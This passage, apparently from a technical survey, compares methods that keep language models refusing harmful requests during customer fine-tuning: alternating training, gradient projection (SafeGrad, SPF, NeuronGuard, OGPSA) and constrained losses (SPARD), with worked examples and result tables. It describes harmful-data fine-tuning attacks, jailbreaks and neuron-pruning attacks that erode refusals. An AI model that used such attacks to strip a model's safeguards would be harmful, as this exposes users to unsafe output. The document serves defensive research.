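On SST-2, the penalty roughly halved the effect of the split on the harmful score. Moving from a 900/100 split to 100/900 raised the score by 5.6 points with Lisa and by 11.1 points without the penalty. With no safety steps, the penalty still kept the harmful score at 32.0, but it lowered accuracy by nine points.

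On GSM8K, Lisa's harmful score hardly changed with how the steps were split between the safety and customer data, but accuracy fell from 18.7 to 14.3 as the customer data got more steps. Huang and colleagues write that more customer steps raise accuracy on both datasets until the safety steps become too few, but their GSM8K figures don't show this. Some of the fall may be noise, because another table in the paper gives Llama-2-7B an accuracy of 17.9 under Lisa's default settings. But a penalty strong enough to keep the harmful score steady may also have kept the model from learning the mathematics.

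### Drift or too little weight?

Changing the split of steps also changes the weight on the safety data. When the steps are small, taking 900 safety steps for every 100 customer steps is much like setting λ to 9, and taking 100 safety steps for every 900 customer steps is much like setting it to about 0.11. The rise from 37.3 to 48.4 could therefore come mostly from this 81-fold cut in the safety weight rather than from drift.

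The one-weight example shows both effects. With 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps per cycle, a learning rate of 0.001 and no penalty, w settles at 0.94 after the customer block and 0.85 after the safety block. The minimum of L_task + 0.11 L_safe is at 0.9, so most of the distance from 0.5 comes from the low weight on the safety loss, and drift moves w about 0.05 to either side of 0.9. With μ = 9, the same schedule ends at 0.64. The penalty reduces the swing, but it also acts like a larger λ because it holds back the long customer block more than the short safety block.

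The weight doesn't fully explain the results of the language-model experiments. If it did, the 900/100 run should also have missed the minimum of the equally weighted sum, in the other direction, but its summed gradient came close to zero. This is probably because SST-2 is so easy that 100 customer steps per cycle were enough to learn it.

Shortening the cycle to one safety step and then nine customer steps would separate the two effects, because it would remove most of the drift while keeping the 1:9 ratio and therefore the weight. Huang and colleagues kept the cycle at 1,000 steps whenever they varied the split, so their tests don't show whether a shorter cycle would have made the penalty unnecessary.

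### Where the penalty comes from

The penalty on drift comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sharing their data. A server sends the current weights to some of the devices, each trains on its own data for a while, and the server averages the weights they return. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* that when devices hold different kinds of data, long local training moves each one towards its own best weights and away from the best shared ones. Their method, FedProx, adds the term (μ/2)‖w − wᵗ‖² to each device's loss, where wᵗ denotes the weights the server sent out. Lisa uses the same term while alternating between two datasets, instead of training many devices in parallel.

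In these experiments, training became less stable as the data differed more between devices, and a positive μ made it more stable. When every device had the same kind of data, a positive μ could slow training. In the most heterogeneous settings, the full method, which also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over plain averaging.

Some of the theory from this field covers inexact solutions, which Lisa's theorem leaves out. Li and colleagues let each device solve its problem roughly, as long as it shrinks the gradient of its penalized loss to a set fraction of its starting size. The more the devices' losses differ, the smaller that fraction has to be. They also need μ to exceed a limit on how sharply a loss can curve downwards, a condition they call "sufficient but not necessary". Their result is for averaging across devices,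 so it doesn't apply directly to alternating between datasets, but it suggests that a theorem for Lisa wouldn't need exact solutions.

Pathak and Wainwright (*FedSplit*, 2020) proved that FedProx has the same flaw as the one-weight example. Even with full data and exact solutions, it settles at a point that generally isn't the minimum of the summed loss. Taking several plain gradient steps between averages has the same result. Both methods are correct if all the losses share a minimizer, which Pathak and Wainwright call unrealistic for federated learning. A shared minimizer may be more realistic for a provider with an honest customer, because a large model can often learn to classify film reviews without unlearning any refusals. The losses don't share one when the customer's file contains harmful examples, so the bias is likely to be largest in the case Lisa was built for.

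Missing the exact minimum may not do much harm. In simulations with 25 devices and 500 data points on each, *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) confirmed that neither FedAvg nor FedProx reached a stationary point of the joint loss, but found that both estimated the underlying model with low error. Real training also stops before it reaches any minimum. However, those devices were helping to estimate one model, whereas a provider and an attacker want different ones.

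A fine-tuning provider may also have little reason to alternate in long blocks, because it has both datasets on the same machine and can combine their gradients at every step. Federated learning uses long blocks because sending weights to and from phones is slow. Li and colleagues say that their analysis does not show faster convergence than ordinary distributed training, in which the devices combine their gradients at every step, and that local training can do worse when the data differ.

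### Switching at every step

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied two losses that take different kinds of data. Cross-entropy loss trains on example answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers usually train on one and then the other, and the second stage partly undoes the first. Computing both losses at every step avoids this but takes more memory and time, which is one good reason to alternate between them instead.

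Their first method, ALRIGHT, tosses a weighted coin at each step. With probability α it takes a step on the preference loss, and otherwise on the cross-entropy loss. The average step is then

α g_pref + (1 − α) g_task

where g_pref is the gradient of the preference loss. This is the gradient of the weighted sum, so in expectation the alternation does the same as mixing, with more noise. Nor do the weights have long to drift. With α = 0.1, the average run of consecutive cross-entropy steps is 10, compared with 900 in Lisa's default setting, although the share of steps is the same.

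Fernando and colleagues proved that the gap between ALRIGHT's weighted loss and the best possible one shrinks roughly like log T/√T over T steps. They also constructed an example in which training on one loss and then the other leaves a gap that never closes. Both proofs treat the language model as a softmax over fixed features, as if only its last layer were trainable, which makes the losses convex. Huang and colleagues cite this work as theoretical support for bi-state optimization, but the theorems show only that alternating beats training in sequence, not that it beats mixing. They also assume a random choice between the losses at every step, whereas bi-state optimization alternates in blocks of hundreds of steps.

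The second method, MAXRIGHT, takes each step on whichever loss is further from its best value, after weighting. Checking both losses at every step is slow, so a faster version checks them every k steps and reuses the old values in between. Comparing the two versions gave the clearest evidence about drift. On Pythia-1B, a small open model, checking at every step kept the two losses close to the intended balance. With k = 1,000, the model swung widely between them and ended far from the best trade-off. This agrees with the diagnosis of Huang and colleagues, using a different model and a different pair of losses.

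On Llama-3-8B, the researchers compared these methods with a mixed loss and sequential training. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to reference answers from the preference dataset.

| Method | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence (matching split of training time) | 57.19 | 65.62 | 59.38 |
| Mixed loss | 81.88 | 84.22 | 88.42 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28 | 85.78 | 87.34 |
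| MAXRIGHT | 86.56 | 86.09 | 83.75 |

Both alternating methods did about as well as mixing and far better than training in sequence. All four methods scored between 72.3% and 75.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Alternating took about as long as training in sequence, while mixing took up to 58% longer.

How much of this applies to a provider depends on its safety data. Refusals and ordinary customer examples both use cross-entropy on a prompt and an answer, so they fit in one batch, and mixing them takes no more computing resources per example than alternating. Alternating would save resources if the provider's safety data were preference pairs, with a refusal preferred to a harmful answer. Neither paper tested that case with a hostile customer. Fernando and colleagues measured which answers a judge preferred, not whether the model refused harmful requests. Huang and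 colleagues used only supervised refusals and did not test safety training by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

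## Removing the part of the customer's gradient that raises the safety loss

Mixing and alternating both fix the influence of the safety data before training starts, through λ or the split of steps. Supporters of gradient projection think this is why both schemes fail against a determined customer. When Yi and colleagues raised the harmful ratio from 5% to 25%, the harmful score of a model trained on mixed batches rose from 3.1 to 37.5, and Lisa's rose from 13.1 to 44.5. They attribute this to gradient conflict, in which harmful examples make g_task oppose g_safe. When the trainer adds the two gradients, the longer one mostly determines the direction of the update.

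The threshold for λ in mixed batches, rewritten in terms of lengths and angles, shows how this can happen. A step on the weighted sum raises the safety loss whenever

λ < |cos| × ‖g_task‖ / ‖g_safe‖

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two conflicting gradients. If the cosine is only −0.05 but the customer's gradient is fifty times as long as the safety gradient, λ has to exceed 2.5. The ratio tends to be largest while the model still refuses reliably and g_safe is short. Each step then does little damage, but a job has thousands of steps.

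The proposed remedy removes the component of g_task that points against g_safe before each step. The customer's data then can't raise the safety loss to first order, however large its gradient is, and the provider doesn't have to find a new λ for each customer.

### Origins in continual and multi-task learning

The idea comes from continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) introduced a method, GEM, that stores some examples from each earlier task and doesn't let an update for the new task raise the loss on any of them. To first order, this means that the update g̃ must not have a negative inner product with the gradient g_k of any earlier task k. GEM uses the permitted gradient that is closest to the new task's own gradient g, which *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong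 Learning* (2019) writes as

minimize over g̃: ½ ‖g − g̃‖² subject to g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

The trainer has to compute a gradient for every earlier task and solve this problem at every step. A-GEM, from *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018), protects only the average loss over the stored examples. It computes one reference gradient, g_ref, on a random batch of them. With a single constraint, the solution has a simple form. If g · g_ref is zero or positive, g stays as it is. Otherwise

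g̃ = g − (g · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

which is g without its component along g_ref. A fine-tuning service fits this picture well. Refusing harmful requests is the earlier task, the customer's job is the new one, and the safety data is the memory.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu et al., 2020) proposes PCGrad for models that learn several tasks at once, none of which has priority. PCGrad therefore treats the tasks alike. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the component that points against the other, then adds the results. It leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged.

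*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, restates the convergence theorem for PCGrad. PCGrad reaches a Pareto-stationary point if the two losses are convex and differentiable, their average has a Lipschitz gradient, and the step size is small enough. At such a point, some weighted average of the two gradients is zero, so no small step lowers both losses. Every point on the trade-off frontier is Pareto-stationary, so a provider can't use the theorem to predict how safe the resulting model will be.

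The same paper argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to analyse. It also argues that PCGrad works well only if it projects the gradients in a random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part is not always right. The lack of an objective matters to a provider too, because with a weighted sum the provider can at least say what the finished model is supposed to minimize.

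### SafeGrad

Yi and colleagues brought projection to customer fine-tuning in August 2025. Each step of their method, SafeGrad, goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of customer data and compute g_task.
2. Draw a batch of safety data and compute g_safe.
3. Compute the inner product g_task · g_safe.
4. If it is negative, replace g_task with g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe. If not, leave g_task alone.
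5. Update the weights: θ ← θ − η (g_task + λ g_safe).

This is A-GEM's rule with the safety gradient added. Projection alone leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. The added term lowers the loss, as in mixed batches, and so gives some margin for errors in the first-order approximation. The default λ is 1 (the paper writes ρ).

In the main experiments, the customer's file has 1,000 examples and the provider has 100 safety examples. Ten passes over the customer's file in batches of ten take 1,000 steps. If the safety batches also have ten examples each, training uses each safety example 100 times.

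### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, and at the current step

g_task = (3, −4) and g_safe = (0, 2)

Only the second weight affects the safety loss, and the customer's gradient (3, −4) and the safety gradient g_safe = (0, 2) have opposite signs on it. Their inner product is −8. With λ = 1, the plain sum is (3, −2), and its inner product with g_safe is −4, so a small descent step of size η raises the safety loss by about 4η. The plain sum lowers the safety loss only if λ exceeds 2.

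SafeGrad detects the conflict and subtracts −8/4 = −2 times g_safe from g_task, which leaves (3, 0). Adding g_safe gives (3, 2), and the safety loss now falls by 4η. The task loss falls by only η, compared with 17η for the plain sum.

The table compares this with other ways of combining the same two gradients. The last two columns give the first-order change in each loss, in multiples of η.

| Rule | Step | Task loss | Safety loss |
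|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gradient alone | (3, −4) | −25 | +8 |
| Plain sum | (3, −2) | −17 | +4 |
| Project g_task, add nothing (A-GEM) | (3, 0) | −9 | 0 |
| Project g_task, add g_safe (SafeGrad) | (3, 2) | −1 | −4 |
| Project both, then add (PCGrad) | (3.96, 0.72) | −9 | −1.44 |
| Project g_safe, add g_task | (3.96, −3.28) | −25 | +6.56 |

The gradients conflict much more in this example than in any case that Yi and colleagues report. The cosine is −0.8 here, compared with −0.05 in their experiments when a quarter of the customer's data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Projection keeps a share 1 − cos² of the progress that the customer's gradient would have made on the task loss. That share is 36% in this example, 99.75% at a cosine of −0.05 and 97% at −0.16.

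The added safety gradient can harm the task more, because SafeGrad stops g_task from raising the safety loss but lets λ g_safe raise the task loss. In the example, any λ above 1.125 raises the task loss. Putting safety first in this way may be right when the customer is hostile, but it also worsens task performance for honest customers.

Projection also acts on the whole batch at once. If a batch holds nine film reviews and one harmful answer, the trainer computes a single g_task for all ten and removes only its component along g_safe. The rest of what the harmful answer teaches stays in the update. The provider's protection therefore depends on how well its safety data covers what the harmful examples teach.

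### Measuring safety against the original model

SafeGrad also changes the safety loss. The usual one is cross-entropy on written refusals, which looks only at the probability of the particular words in each refusal. Yi and colleagues instead compare the model's predictions with those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original distribution P over the next token and a new distribution Q, it is

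D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

summed over every possible token t. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The safety loss is its average over the safety data, with P from the original weights θ₀, which stay frozen, and Q from the weights in training.

Suppose the original model begins its answer to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I can't help with that") with probability 0.90, "Sorry" with probability 0.09 and "Sure" with probability 0.01. The provider's written refusal begins with "Sorry". Cross-entropy on that word is 2.4, so training pushes the model to reword a refusal it was already going to give. If the customer's data then shifts the three probabilities to 0.60, 0.09 and 0.31, the model is far more likely to comply, but the cross-entropy on "Sorry" is still 2.4. The KL divergence between the original and current probabilities rises from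 0 to 0.33.

Yi and colleagues find the KL loss most useful when the provider has very few safety examples, probably because with this loss each example carries information about every token the model might have produced.

The KL loss and its gradient are both zero at the original weights, so SafeGrad's first step is a step on the customer's data with no protection. The safety gradient appears only once the model's answers start to change. In this respect the KL loss resembles Lisa's penalty on drift, but it measures drift in the model's answers to safety prompts instead of in its weights. It penalizes every change in those answers, including improvements, so if the original model complies with one of the harmful requests, the loss trains it to keep complying. The loss therefore suits a provider whose starting model already refuses well, as Yi and colleagues assume.

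### SPF

Zhang, Ma and colleagues proposed Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF) in January 2026. It uses a single safety example throughout, in which a user asks "How can I bypass safety checks?" and the model declines in two short sentences. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute g_task on a batch of customer data (64 examples in their runs).
2. Compute g_safe on the one safety example, at the current weights.
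3. If g_task · g_safe is zero or positive, take an ordinary step along g_task.
4. If it is negative, reshape both gradients into blocks, one matrix G_task and one matrix G_safe for each group of weights.
5. In each block, find the top k directions of G_safe with a singular value decomposition (SVD), remove them from G_task, and step along what is left.

An SVD writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. Each piece combines one pattern across the rows with one pattern across the columns. SPF collects the row patterns of the k largest pieces as the columns of a matrix U, and replaces the customer's block with

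G_task − U Uᵀ G_task

This removes more than SafeGrad does. Take a block of two rows and two columns, with a semicolon between the rows:

G_safe = [0 0; 2 0] and G_task = [3 1; −4 5]

The inner product is −8 again. SafeGrad's projection removes only the −4 and leaves [3 1; 0 5]. The safety gradient's only row pattern here is the second row alone, so SPF with k = 1 clears that whole row and leaves [3 1; 0 0]. This also removes the 5, which had no first-order effect on the safety loss. The customer's gradient alone would have lowered the task loss by 51η, compared with 35η after SafeGrad's projection and 10η after SPF's.

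Removing so much may be why a single safety example can protect against many kinds of request. In a typical layer, each row of weights produces one output, so a row pattern is a direction in which the layer's output can move. Once SPF has removed that pattern, the customer's step can't push the output in that direction for any input, not just the safety example.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested different safety examples on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using mathematics problems mixed with harmful data. An example about one kind of harm, such as cracking a WiFi password, protected well against requests of that kind but not always against others. Three general examples did about as well as one another and as a gradient averaged over 64 varied examples.

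With k = 10, SPF removes only about 0.24% of the dimensions of a block with 4,096 rows. In the same setting, Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that ten directions were enough to stop almost all harmful answers, while 100 or more noticeably lowered mathematics accuracy and lengthened training. They recommend a k of 10 to 20. That advice would need to change for small adapters, because the matrix A in a rank-8 LoRA adapter has only eight rows, and with k = 10 SPF would remove its entire gradient at every conflicting step.

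SPF is also less exact than SafeGrad in two ways. It tests for conflict once, over the whole model, and then projects every block, including those where the customer's gradient was helping safety. It also removes only the top k directions of G_safe, so the remaining step can still have a negative inner product with the safety gradient. In the gradients that Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured, the top ten directions accounted for 85% to 90% of the squared length. The part outside the top directions is probably smaller for their one short example, since each token adds at most one direction to the gradient of an ordinary weight matrix.

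Finally, SPF never adds the safety gradient to the step. The model doesn't train on refusals, so nothing corrects any safety erosion that gets through. Safety can improve only when the customer's data happens to improve it, which SPF permits. Compared with SafeGrad, SPF spares the provider from collecting safety data and choosing λ, but it gives up the safety margin that the added term provides.

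### What the optimizer does to the projected gradient

Both papers write their algorithms as plain gradient steps but run their experiments with AdamW. AdamW averages the gradient with those from recent steps and then rescales each weight's step, so the resulting step may not be perpendicular to g_safe.

For example, suppose g_safe is (1, 1) and the projected customer gradient is (3, −3). Their inner product is zero. If AdamW shrinks the first weight's step tenfold because its gradients have been large, the step becomes (0.3, −3). The inner product is now −2.7, and the safety loss rises. If AdamW had shrunk the second weight's step instead, the safety loss would have fallen. Averaging with older gradients has a similar effect, because the trainer projected those against older safety gradients.

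SafeGrad is partly protected against this because λ g_safe is part of what AdamW receives. SPF lacks that protection, and its guarantees are derived for plain stochastic gradient descent. Zhang, Ma and colleagues set AdamW's averaging parameter to 0.5 instead of the usual 0.9, so older gradients fade quickly. A trainer could avoid the problem by projecting AdamW's finished step instead of the gradient that goes into it, but neither algorithm does so. The experiments with both algorithms therefore show how well projection works with AdamW, and the geometric argument applies only approximately.

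### Which gradient should give way

When the customer's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, SafeGrad and SPF always change the customer's. That makes sense if the customer may be an attacker, but it's less clear which gradient should change if the customer is honest.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, leave the choice to chance. They are concerned with attacks on the finished model, and the customer data in their experiments is harmless. The attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and pruning, in which an attacker with access to the weights switches off the few neurons that refusals depend on. Their safety loss has three parts:

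- cross-entropy on a standard refusal to harmful requests;
- the same cross-entropy with the most safety-relevant 5% of neurons in each layer switched off, so that other neurons learn to refuse as well;
- a KL divergence that keeps the model's predictions similar with and without those neurons.

The trainer finds the neurons by fitting a simple classifier in each layer that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and it refits these classifiers every 200 steps.

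When g_task and g_safe conflict, NeuronGuard picks one of them at random, removes its component along the other, and adds the two. In the two-weight example, half of the conflicting steps would be SafeGrad's (3, 2) and half would be (3.96, −3.28), the last row of the table. On average the task loss falls by 13η and the safety loss rises by 1.28η. Projecting g_safe protects the task from the safety data but leaves the customer's full gradient in the step, where it can raise the safety loss. This means the two objectives aren't guaranteed to progress in directions that don't oppose each other, although Gao and colleagues write that they always do. The rule is safe enough when the conflict is mild and the two gradients are about equally long, but it would let a hostile customer's harmful gradient through untouched at half of the conflicting steps.

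Projecting both gradients, as PCGrad does, avoids this weakness. With two tasks, to first order, it lowers each loss by 1 − cos² times the squared length of that loss's gradient, so neither can rise. Gao and colleagues rejected it because it shrinks the update more than necessary. They also tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SST-2, where it gave an accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.92 for the random rule, and attack success rates of 6% to 22% across six attacks, compared with 0% to 4%. The geometry doesn't explain such a large drop in accuracy, because at a mild angle the two rules give nearly the same step. Until someone repeats the result with another safety loss, it's weak evidence against projecting both.

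Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, always project the safety gradient. They study the provider's own safety training, before any customer arrives. There the aim is to make the model safer without making it worse at everything else, so general ability is the earlier task that needs protecting. Their method, OGPSA, computes gradients on small sets of ordinary data, one on helpfulness and one on truthfulness, and builds a matrix U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning them. It then updates the model with

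g_safe − U (Uᵀ g_safe)

The method projects the safety gradient whether or not there is a conflict, so it also removes any part of that gradient that would have improved general ability. Sun and colleagues show that, among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, the projected direction lowers the safety loss fastest. This is because any permitted direction is perpendicular to the removed part, so its inner product with g_safe depends only on the remaining part and is largest when the direction lines up with that part. GEM's constraint would permit more directions, because it also allows the earlier losses to fall.

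The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after preference training with DPO on safety data. Higher is better throughout.

| | StrongReject (safety) | SimpleQA (facts) | IFEval (following instructions) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.83 | 3.33 | 64.33 | 73.50 |
| DPO | 63.60 | 1.57 | 63.22 | 73.43 |
| DPO with 10,000 general examples mixed in | 46.89 | 3.29 | 62.85 | 73.21 |
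| DPO with OGPSA | 72.64 | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.79 |

Mixing in general data restored factual accuracy but gave up most of the gain in safety. OGPSA also restored factual accuracy and made the model safer than DPO alone did, but it lost a little more than half a point on MMLU. The comparison isn't quite fair to mixing, since the researchers tried only one ratio, about one general example for each safety example. When they used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO, OGPSA reduced safety, with the StrongReject score falling from 90.48 to 87.37, but improved ability, with IFEval rising from 57.30 to 63.03.

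They also varied the reference data. With only helpfulness data, the SimpleQA score was 1.94, hardly better than with plain DPO, and with only truthfulness data it was 3.17. Projection protected the abilities that the reference gradients represented and did little for the others. The same limit presumably applies to SafeGrad and SPF, which rely on a small set of refusals or a single refusal.

### Fixed directions in weight space

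Some methods use a safety direction chosen before fine-tuning starts. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes the difference between the model's weights before and after safety training. Once the customer's job has finished, it compares each layer's LoRA update with this difference and, if the update points too far away from it, projects the update onto the space the difference spans. Yi and colleagues therefore class it as a post-fine-tuning defence. AsFT, from 2025, uses the same difference during fine-tuning. It adds a penalty to the task loss on the part of the update that lies outside the safety direction, which discourages such movement without forbidding it. Neither method computes a safety gradient at each step or mixes refusals into the job. Both need the weights from before safety training, which a provider has for its own models but may not have for someone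 else's.

A fixed direction can go out of date as the weights move. When Sun and colleagues computed OGPSA's reference directions only once, the SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.50, no better than with plain DPO. Refreshing them every five steps gave 3.35. When Gao and colleagues replaced their regularly updated set of safety neurons with one chosen in advance, the success rate of the pruning attack rose from 4% to 29%. Neither experiment used the difference between two sets of weights as the direction, and such a difference may stay useful for longer than a gradient. SafeGrad and SPF avoid this problem by recomputing the safety gradient at every step.

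## Setting a limit on the safety loss instead of trading it off

Gradient projection depends only on direction. It corrects a conflicting customer step in the same way whether the safety loss stands at 0.01 or at 0.9. A provider may care more about the level. A small rise does little harm while the model still refuses reliably, but beyond some point no gain on the customer's task is worth it. The corresponding problem is

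minimize over θ: L_task(θ) subject to L_safe(θ) ≤ τ

where τ is a limit that the provider chooses. Below the limit, the customer's data can train the model as if there were no safety data. At the limit, safety takes priority.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that developers should use this form whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. One of their reasons is accountability, since raising τ openly relaxes the requirement, while lowering λ can pass for ordinary tuning. They accept that a weighted sum suits softer preferences.

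### What a Lagrange multiplier does

A Lagrange multiplier is the safety weight at which minimizing the weighted sum gives the same solution as minimizing the task loss under the safety limit. It also measures how much the task loss would fall for each small unit of extra safety loss the provider allowed.

In the one-weight model from the discussion of alternation, L_safe = w²/2 and L_task = (w − 1)²/2. A limit of τ = 0.02 on the safety loss allows w up to 0.2. The task loss falls as w increases to 1, so the best permitted value is 0.2. The weighted sum L_task + λ L_safe is lowest at w = 1/(1 + λ), which equals 0.2 when λ = 4.

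If a second customer has the task loss (w − 2)²/2 and λ is still 4, training ends at w = 0.4, where the safety loss is 0.08, four times the limit. Meeting the limit for this customer takes λ = 9. But λ = 9 would hold the first customer at w = 0.1, worsening task performance to make the model safer than the provider required. A fixed λ sets only the relative weight of the two losses, so the level of safety depends on the customer's task loss.

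The provider doesn't need to know the multiplier in advance, because the trainer can adjust it after every step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ (L_safe − τ))

Here η_λ is a step size. The weight rises while the safety loss is above the limit and falls while the loss is below it. Setting η_λ to zero keeps the weight fixed.

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with a multiplier on a small binary classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values spread over six orders of magnitude, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. The 14 smallest weights left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The multiplier reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. They concede that a finer search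 might have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, so the experiment shows only that a multiplier is easier to tune.

Sometimes no weight λ gives the best model within the safety limit. Changing λ moves the model along the trade-off frontier, as argued earlier, but the weighted sum skips any stretch where the frontier is concave. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing cos x subject to sin x ≤ τ, for x between 0 and π/2. If τ is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. The weighted sum cos x + λ sin x is lowest at π/2 for any λ below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for any λ above 1, where the task loss is at its highest. The simple multiplier update also fails to converge here without damping. It is unknown whether the frontier between refusals and customer tasks has concave stretches.

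A provider can also keep λ fixed and penalize only the excess over the limit:

L_task + λ max(L_safe − τ, 0)

In the one-weight example, training now ends at exactly w = 0.2 for the first customer with any λ of 4 or more, and for the second with any λ of 9 or more, so a λ of 20 works for both. In the cosine example, any λ above about 1.73 gives π/6. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes this penalty for a provider's own safety training by reinforcement learning, and claims that it comes with a guarantee the multiplier method lacks. Ramirez and colleagues criticize putting a fixed weight on the whole loss, but they exempt penalties on the violation.

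### SPARD's correction

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, apply the limit to customer fine-tuning without a multiplier. Each step of their optimizer goes as follows:

1. Take an ordinary step on a batch of customer data, from θ to θ⁺.
2. Compute the safety loss on a batch of safety data at θ⁺.
3. If it is at or below τ, keep θ⁺.
4. If it is above τ, compute g_safe at θ⁺ and move to θ⁺ − a g_safe, where a is the smaller of (L_safe − τ)/‖g_safe‖² and a fixed cap.

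The formula in step 4 gives the shortest move that brings the safety loss back to the limit, to first order. Moving by −a g_safe lowers the loss by about a‖g_safe‖², and any movement perpendicular to g_safe would add distance without lowering it further. Setting a‖g_safe‖² equal to the excess over the limit gives the formula. If the safety loss is 0.9, the limit is 0.5 and the squared length of g_safe is 4, then a = (0.9 − 0.5)/4 = 0.1. Moving by −0.1 g_safe lowers the loss by about 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, back to 0.5.

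The cap, which Chen and colleagues call a trust region, is there because the first-order estimate holds only near θ⁺. In their experiments it equals the learning rate, 0.00005. With that cap, the trainer in the example would move by 0.00005 times g_safe instead of 0.1 times, and the safety loss would fall by 0.0002 instead of 0.4. Getting back to the limit would take about 2,000 such corrections, even if the customer's data did no further damage. The cap applies unless the squared length of g_safe is at least 20,000 times the excess.

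While the cap applies, the optimizer takes a customer step and then, if the safety loss is over the limit, a safety step at the same learning rate. That is close to gradient descent on the excess penalty with λ = 1. Chen and colleagues present the method as removing the need to tune a weight, but the ratio of the cap to the learning rate acts as one. (They also train with AdamW, which rescales steps, so the arithmetic holds only for the algorithm as written.)

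Their own test shows that the cap sets the trade-off between safety and accuracy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with added harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data. Removing the cap, so that the limit was fully enforced, lowered the average attack success rate from 9.45% to 5.03%. It also lowered mathematics accuracy from 85.77% to 81.92%, and they chose to keep the cap.

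Chen and colleagues give no guarantee that training converges to a model whose safety loss is within the limit. They argue that the method corrects itself, because any excess left after one step triggers another correction at the next.

### The optimizer or the safety data?

SPARD also chooses its safety data for each customer. It starts from a pool of refusals from four datasets and scores each by its similarity to the closest example in the customer's file. It then picks a subset that balances high scores against variety and is 3% of the size of the customer's data. For variety, it uses a determinantal point process, which favours sets whose members differ from one another.

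Chen and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the safety data, each with and without the limit, to separate the effect of this selection from that of the optimizer. Without the limit, the safety examples are just mixed into the training batches. The table gives the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over four attacks. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack counts as successful if the answer is rated above 2.

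| Safety data | Mixed in, no limit | With SPARD's optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar to the customer's data | 82.11 | 58.82 |
| Random | 73.59 | 15.85 |
| Most similar | 74.62 | 16.51 |
| Similar and varied (SPARD's selection) | 74.90 | 9.45 |

The rate was 19.02 for the original model and 87.93 after fine-tuning with no defence. Most of the reduction came from the optimizer, which cut the rate by almost 58 points with randomly chosen data. The selection then removed another 6.4 points, but without the optimizer it did no better than random choice. Mathematics accuracy stayed between 84.95 and 85.77 in all four runs with the optimizer, compared with 86.77 for undefended fine-tuning.

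The comparison changes both the weight on the safety data and the rule for applying it, so it doesn't show that the limit itself caused the difference. Mixing in 3% safety data gives a λ of about 0.03 by example count, while SPARD's optimizer can take a full safety step after every customer step. Mixed batches with λ near 1 would have been a fairer control.

The last column also shows how much the optimizer depends on its data, since the least similar examples left the rate at 58.82. However, the test favors selection by similarity. The customer's file contains the attacker's examples, which come from the same four datasets as the refusals, so choosing refusals close to the file partly means choosing refusals close to the attack. Chen and colleagues note that when a customer's data is far from every available safety dataset, the similarity scores become nearly equal, leaving only variety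 to guide the selection.

### What an average hides

L_safe is an average over many safety examples, so it can stay within its limit even if the loss rises sharply on a few of them. Suppose fine-tuning raises the loss by 2.0 on 5% of the examples and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by only 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.1, which a provider might well accept. But a rise of 2.0 in the log loss of a whole answer means the model gives that refusal about a seventh of its former probability, so it may no longer refuse those prompts.

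The average can hide even more harm if some examples improve, because the improvements offset it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a scoring model gives two answers costs of −10 and 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the language model meets an average limit of zero while half its answers are unsafe. They also trained a model that started with an average cost under the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. An algorithm with an average limit made it no safer, but one that penalized each unsafe answer separately reduced the number of unsafe answers. They studied a provider's own reinforcement learning, but the arithmetic is the same for a customer's job.

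Damage from fine-tuning seems to be uneven. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on SST-2 with 0%, 10% and 20% harmful data and tracked each safety example. Some examples were prone to being forgotten whatever the share of harmful data.

### Limiting the share of damaged examples

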